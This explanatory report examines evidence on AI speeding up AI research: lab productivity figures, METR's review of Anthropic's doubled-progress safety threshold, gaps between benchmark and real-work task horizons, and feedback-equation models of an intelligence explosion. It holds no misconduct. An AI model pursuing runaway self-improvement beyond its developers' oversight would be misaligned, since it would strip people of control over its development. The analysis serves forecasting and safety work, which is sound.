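Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the eightfold growth in code but says it is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware lists other internal figures from the company. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. In May 2026, it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. On a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos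 Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much the value of research rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the working day on code, and the value of the research is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5. If AI helps only with the code, the value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. If they substitute poorly, researchers move their time to the other work, so coding has to become enormously faster to produce eight times the code. If they substitute well, researchers spend nearly the whole day coding, so each hour of coding needs to produce only about four times as much.

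Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was. In METR's trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. Correcting for that reduces the eightfold growth to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is of little use, as a colleague suggested, the uplift falls to 1.6. Kwa considers an uplift of about 2.5 reasonable, but others at METR disagree.

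But wordier AI code is unlikely to explain most of the recent growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old average in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than older ones. On Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 would make software progress 1.8 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate from the AECI, but the spring code figures can't confirm what caused an acceleration that began the previous autumn.

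OpenAI's figures suggest that more code does not necessarily mean faster research. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads them as evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and code per contributor had climbed steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 argues that because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, AI should be speeding up research by a similar amount at both companies.

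A flat number of experiments could mean that compute is the bottleneck, as Tadepalli's argument suggests. The number could also stay flat while researchers choose better experiments or run larger ones. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly in 2026, so its research was still progressing. But the flat count weakens the inference that more code means more research. Anthropic has not published an equivalent figure.

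A randomised trial outside the laboratories found a similar gap between work started and work finished. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code, for two months. Six months later, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted any more papers. These researchers had not used coding agents before, and papers take a long time to write, so the trial may have ended too soon to detect an increase. AI research may also differ, because many of its experiments give results within hours or days. Still, the trial shows that a count of early activity can rise well before any measurable gain in results.

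### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic has committed itself to watching for a particular speed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
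- It is plausible that the cause is AI automating that research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

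METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. By early November, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

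Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The main estimate of around two supports her on speed, and the threshold requires only a plausible link to AI, so METR's 80% doesn't have to be exact. But the AECI interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below two, and METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace at some earlier time without much help from AI, the same recent progress could fall short of the policy's definition of a doubling.

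## Performance in real work

In November 2026, Naam looked at the longest tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time, comparing the lengths predicted from benchmark scores with those observed inside OpenAI and Google. The predicted lengths were 33 times longer at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google, and the gap was growing. Naam had already argued against runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), and he thinks the new data should make forecasters expect slower progress.

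### How Naam got 33 and 41

Naam used a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the link between ECI scores and METR's time horizons to predict how long a task the model should manage. His predictions are therefore not METR measurements. The factors of 33 and 41 come from estimates for the same models that the company data cover.

He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies observed horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing like with like therefore shrinks the gap to about a quarter of its size. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, were 111 and 114 times too long.

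Twelve minutes is less than half the 25 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, also at 80% success. But a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, performance in real work is about 20 months behind performance on benchmarks. A constant delay would be compatible with rapid progress, so it matters a great deal whether performance in real work is also improving more slowly.

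### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's two *Research acceleration* reports (2026) describe how its research staff use coding agents. For the first, in September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks staff gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

Naam used OpenAI's November report, which uses a revised method. The first two rows below show the report's success rates for tasks that agents finished without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough calculations that apply METR's curve to those rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

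| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

In October, the log-odds of success fell from −0.16 for the shorter tasks to −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46 for each doubling in length. At that rate, reaching 80% success, a log-odds of 1.39, would require halving the task length 3.4 times, from 2.8 hours to 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

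At 50% success, task length doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's 3.6 to four months, but at 80% success it hardly changed. Over the same seven months, a benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold. The gap between the benchmark and real work would therefore have tripled at 80% success but widened by only about half at 50%. The 50% figures are more reliable because they lie in or near the range of task lengths that OpenAI reported, while the 80% figure of 16 minutes is far below it.

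### Is the comparison fair?

Agents fail at some tasks for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length, such as when a researcher asks for something impossible or forgets to give the agent access to a file it needs. Naam discusses this objection, as well as the objections that the ECI may not be the best measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.

Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On METR's curve for GPT-5, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 5, but the 50% horizon only from 2 hours 17 minutes to about an hour and a half. Nobody has published the share of impossible requests at OpenAI, but such requests could explain much of the gap at 80%.

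OpenAI's November figures also exclude any task in which a person stepped in, even if the agent would have succeeded alone, whereas nobody steps in during METR's tests. OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If half of the successes still did in October, agents completed about 70% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks, counting those done with help.

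Staff also choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed, EconoTimes reports. If staff learned to pick tasks that agents do well, success rates would rise even with the same model. If they gave better agents harder work, the rates would understate the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a sample of old requests and running every new model on them.

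Errors in METR's human times are too small to explain the 33-fold gap. ErnestScribbler found that these errors could shift the horizons by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction, which would reduce the gap to 14-fold at the lowest. The observed horizons of 9 and 12 minutes may be less certain, because both fall in the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time barely predicts difficulty for AI. If OpenAI's work follows the same pattern, its 80% horizon could almost as easily be 30 minutes, which would reduce the gap to 13-fold.

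Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean a company can rely on AI to finish many hours of ordinary work. He says this is because testers need tasks that a program can score, so they leave out much of what makes real jobs messy. His figures are weaker evidence that real-world progress is slow, because the slowdown they show depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this unevenness "jagged" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, because models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people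 find simple. A company whose staff mostly asked for monitoring would report a much longer horizon with the same model.

Google's figure comes from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI changed its own method within two months, so the difference between 9 and 12 minutes is weak evidence of which company's agents are better. But Google's wider assessment is consistent with Naam's view. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components. *Gemini 4 Argon devuelve a Google a la pelea por la IA* (Corpas, 2026) reports that some Google employees also doubted that Argon performed as well in practice as in tests.

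### What OpenAI's staff use agents for

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours only because people direct the work and the system doesn't have to succeed every time.

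Agents that often fail can still be very useful. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. By October the figure was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time doesn't measure useful work, because an agent can spend hours on a dead end. The drop in attendance at OpenAI's internal help desks is better evidence. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

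OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. The question was hypothetical, but respondents had to weigh agents against something they valued. This 1.7-fold uplift is far below the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

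Agents have so far had little influence on what OpenAI works on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output up to August, and the staff OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment. The interviewees said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI contributed ideas as well as labour to the model whose training loss fell so sharply.

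Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure, and the figure doesn't measure how often the work succeeded, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic is far enough ahead that Naam's criticism doesn't apply.

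### Old problems and large programs

While agents were failing at half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation, unsolved since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

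A day later, OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimization, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Linear programming means finding the best plan under a set of limits, and one of the problems was to find an efficient method for it whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came the same month.

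Software engineers had similar successes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

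These projects are thousands of times longer than 12 minutes. They were possible because a computer could check the results. The old version of a program can be used to test the new one, much as Lean can be used to check a proof.

Automatic checking lets a model succeed at long tasks even if it makes frequent mistakes. A model that fails 3% of the time at each step has a 5% chance of completing 100 steps. If every step is checked and the model can retry once after a failure, that chance rises to 91%, assuming the second try is independent of the first. A code rewrite can work this way, with the model fixing each failed test as it comes up.

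Checking also makes rare successes useful. If a model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one proof, and Lean can identify it. If people had to judge the attempts instead and wrongly accepted 5% of the bad ones, they would accept about ten wrong proofs and four correct ones. OpenAI's success rates describe ordinary attempts at ordinary requests, so they don't conflict with the mathematical results, which can be the best of many attempts.

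Checking AI-generated mathematics can take a lot of work. On 6 October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

Much other work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. By the time a research direction has proved right or wrong, nobody can easily try the other 199 options. People also chose the goals of the proofs and rewrites beforehand. Models still do much worse when they have to judge what is worth doing, as METR's staff found when they rated evaluations that models had designed. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that such failures on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

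The limit may matter less for AI research than for most other work. Labs can measure training loss or the speed of their code automatically, so agents can try many changes and keep the ones that help. But small experiments don't always predict what will work in a large training run, and labs can afford only a few large runs.

The proofs are strong evidence against a plateau in mathematics but much weaker evidence of takeoff, because steady progress can also produce a sudden run of famous results. Suppose a model's chance of proving a theorem on one attempt rises from 0.01% to 2%. With 200 attempts, its chance of finding a proof rises from 2% to 98%. The improvement on a single attempt is 5.3 in log-odds. The best scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath improved by about 0.6 log-odds a month between April and September 2026, and at that rate the change would take about nine months. Even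 at that steady rate, models could solve several problems of similar difficulty within weeks of one another.

Laboratories also choose which results to announce. A list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts and the computing cost, so readers can't use it to calculate a success rate and compare it with that of earlier models. And a proof in another field doesn't show that AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI.

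### Companies, profits and productivity

The wider economy has changed much less than mathematics. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

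Profits show even less change. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US economic output by about 0.3%, but this increase comes from spending on AI and doesn't show that AI makes workers more productive.

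None of this is good evidence that capability has plateaued. McKinsey's figure stayed flat while models improved on almost every other measure, so it evidently doesn't track their ability closely. It also wouldn't change if a company that already reports a small effect on profit saw that effect grow tenfold. Businesses need time to change how they work, train staff and decide who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Many could spend years finding uses for existing models even if no better ones appeared.

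Early gains are also hard to see in national statistics. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each saved a hypothetical 5% of their working time, total working time would fall by 0.8%. Other changes in productivity could easily hide a gain of that size spread over two or three years.

Slow adoption is evidence against the strongest claims about current models, because companies would have a large financial reason to quickly adopt an AI that could reliably do most office jobs without help. But results from OpenAI's own staff are a better test of what models can do, because the staff have early access, technical skill and thousands of dollars' worth of computing a day. In October, their agents still failed to finish almost two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, down from seven-eighths in March.

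## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

OpenAI's agents fail most half-day tasks without human help, but they can speed up work on the next model. If the next model helps more, each generation could speed up the development of the one after it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper focuses on software because a laboratory can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

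### The feedback equation

Most models of takeoff adapt an equation that economists already used for technological progress in general. It gives the growth rate of software efficiency, *A*:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that the same effort achieves.

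While people supply the effort, a steady pace requires an ever larger workforce. Once AI can do all of the research, better software enlarges the workforce by itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The equation then becomes

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

with a new constant. The returns parameter *r* is λ/β. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and every improvement makes progress faster. If *r* is below 1, every improvement makes progress slower. At exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals.

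The table shows the equation's results for two values of λ. The faster case follows Chan and colleagues, with λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The slower case changes only λ.

| Doubling of efficiency | Length in months, *r* = 1.39 | Total months | Length in months, *r* = 0.83 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 9.6 |
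| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 29.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.7 | 68.3 |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient. With *r* at 1.39, the nine doublings take about a year and a half, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With *r* at 0.83, they take almost six years, and progress slows to about a third of its starting pace.

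In the faster case, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 19 months, so the equation must fail before then. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, though it can still be faster than exponential without that. The ninth doubling in the table takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Laboratories could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining.

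*r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because doubling the workforce then makes progress 2.6 times as fast, with no loss from duplicated work. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* at 1.39, but progress then takes about 32 months, instead of 17, to become ten times as fast.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* from past data. If progress was steady while the research workforce grew, that growth must have just offset the increasing difficulty of the research. In that case, *r* equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the workforce. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the workforce 2.4-fold, which makes *r* 1.07.

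*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that *r* is probably above 1 because software has improved faster than research effort has grown. Later work narrowed the question to particular fields. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) used data on computer vision, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Tadepalli compares these results with his own and with a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

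| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

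Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they mostly don't account for flaws in the underlying data. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which can miss work in neighbouring fields that also drove progress. They concluded that the debate needs experiments more than further estimates of this kind.

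Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Laboratories' computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates ignore gains from post-training and better scaffolding, which would make it higher. Economists have tested the equation mainly on industries that improve by a few percent a year, so it may not hold for a field that improves many times faster.

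Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all his other inputs together. With his figure for staff, *r* would be about 2.7 if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and 0.8 if it grows twofold, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's figure is for training, however, and Tadepalli argues that the cost of running AI researchers matters instead.

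Tadepalli also rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore has two conditions. Efficiency must improve fast enough to enlarge the AI workforce, and capability must improve fast enough to keep shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do. If only efficiency improves, those human tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

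Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate whether the second condition holds. On his assumptions about how research time divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the required 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments.

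### When ideas need experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so a laboratory with unlimited labour could still run out of chips for experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour (*L*) and experiment compute (*K*) are equally important, research output is

output = (½ *L*^*p* + ½ *K*^*p*)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (σ − 1)/σ

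When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| Growth in labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With σ at 0.5, even infinite labour can at most double output, so the software feedback loop would soon stall, whatever the value of *r*. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute and the loop can continue.

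The middle case supports an explosion less strongly than it appears to. If output grows only with the square root of labour, doubling the AI workforce raises effective research effort by 41%. An *r* of 1.39 for labour and compute together would become about 0.7 for labour alone. Labour would need a weight of at least 72%, instead of 50%, to keep *r* above 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, and gets opposite results from two versions of its model. In the baseline version, labour can replace compute fairly easily. In the other, progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ is near zero. More efficient algorithms don't remove the compute bottleneck in that version. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment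 of a given size, but they also let laboratories build larger leading models, so the experiments have to get larger too.

The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Scaling laws already allow some predictions from very small runs, and AI could find better ways to make these predictions. But some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones, so researchers can miss them in small tests.

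Most of the laboratory researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint in a future with abundant AI labour. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher stayed nearly flat in 2026, which is consistent with such a bottleneck.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

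In November 2026, Cotra used a similar model to estimate the speedup AI must be giving Anthropic's researchers to explain METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

Cotra's calculation starts with effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency gains. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so all the acceleration had to come from efficiency. If efficiency normally accounts for half of progress, it must grow three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If it normally accounts for two-thirds, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. She widens this range to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up, and AI's share of it, are uncertain.

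She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that AI changed only the labour. On these assumptions, the pace of efficiency gains grows with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. This estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour.

| Weight on labour | Labour needed for efficiency gains twice as fast | Labour needed for gains three times as fast |
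|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's value) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's value) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

If Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, as Tadepalli suspects it had reason to, Cotra's estimate of four to nine times would fall to between two and 4.5 times. If σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could have made efficiency gains three times as fast. So compute and labour are weaker complements than that, Anthropic's researchers got more compute, or the doubling has other causes.

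Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain it keeps rising. If efficiency normally triples every year but grows at 2.5 times that pace for three months, it ends up 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If β is 1, researchers then need 1.5 times as much output to keep up the pace, which raises the labour required from about 6 times to 14 times. Cotra settles on a rough figure of ten and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

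She compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. That is worth much more than ten times as many staff, because people have to coordinate and can't always work in parallel.

Her figure is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but both could be too high. Kwa considered an uplift of 2.5 reasonable, based on the growth in Anthropic's code. In Cotra's model, that would make efficiency gains only 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is at the bottom of the range METR thought plausible. Measuring labour uplift more directly would therefore be a good test of whether AI caused most of the doubling.

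### How strong the loop is now

Both *r* and the table of doublings describe a time when AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. In their analysis, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes the next improvement harder to find, but it also makes models more capable, which speeds up research. If the net effect raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or compute.

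Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would enter a self-sustaining acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 ECI points a year, a 9% gain per point makes productivity grow 3.3-fold a year, while the threshold requires about sevenfold growth. They call this a rough calculation and see signs that the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

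Fast progress doesn't show by itself whether the loop has crossed such a threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this point with a number like a disease's reproduction number, which must exceed 1 for an outbreak to grow. The number compares how much an AI improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder research has become. Extra money, staff or chips can speed up progress while the number stays below 1. A laboratory can also cross the threshold without visibly accelerating at first, especially if each new model takes a long time to build. If the number is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, a small extra gain takes at least six months to double, however fast the research goes.

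Burtsev also shows that laboratories can form a self-sustaining loop together even if none has one alone. If each of two laboratories scores 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from copying or learning from its rival, together they score 1.1. Because METR's study covers only Anthropic, it could miss such a loop.

### The AI Futures model and Davidson's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds the gradual automation of research to the feedback equation. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes writers of *AI 2027*. The model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from their results. In each simulated step, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and research taste determines how much progress it makes from them. The resulting software gains, multiplied by training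 compute, give a new level of effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is in the next step.

AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding completely, but has since revised its methods. The later milestones depend more on research taste. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it.

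*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the model's most aggressive settings from August had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Lifland and colleagues kept the old settings and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. This is a reasonable way to update a model, but the remaining runs were improbable under the original settings, so small mistakes in those settings can matter a great deal. The results were also sensitive to which figures the runs had to match. Also requiring that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May produced slower futures, because AI's contribution then grew less rapidly than in most runs that matched only the November figure. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been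 wrong.

Davidson and Houlden's model is simpler and starts when AI has fully automated AI research. Three main quantities determine what follows:

- the initial speed-up from replacing human researchers, with a range of 2 to 32 times and a median of 8;
- the returns parameter *r*;
- the distance to the limits of software, beyond which no better algorithm exists.

The initial speed-up matters because the earlier table assumes automation begins at today's pace. If progress immediately became eight times as fast, nine doublings would take about two months instead of 17, not counting training time. The limit keeps the result finite. Davidson's summary, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.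 Those years of progress are measured at the recent pace, which came from compute and software together, although the model allows only software to improve.

Lifland and colleagues also checked their model against a toy model by Davidson. Davidson's model assumes that software progress can sustain itself, so we can use it to estimate how fast an explosion would go but not to determine whether one will happen.

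### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, but he thinks the loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures imply a much smaller shortfall, 9% against 15%.

The disagreement is probably about how much AI helps researchers now. If Naam uses the same 15% threshold, his shortfall implies that each ECI point raises research productivity by 1.5% to 3%. Over the 19 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, that would make researchers 1.3 to 1.8 times as productive, while 9% a point would make them about five times as productive. The 1.7-fold uplift implied by OpenAI's survey about giving up its agents is within Naam's range, but the much larger figures from Anthropic's staff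 are above it.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reduces Naam's case to four arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, faster progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and there was no sign of acceleration when Naam wrote in September.

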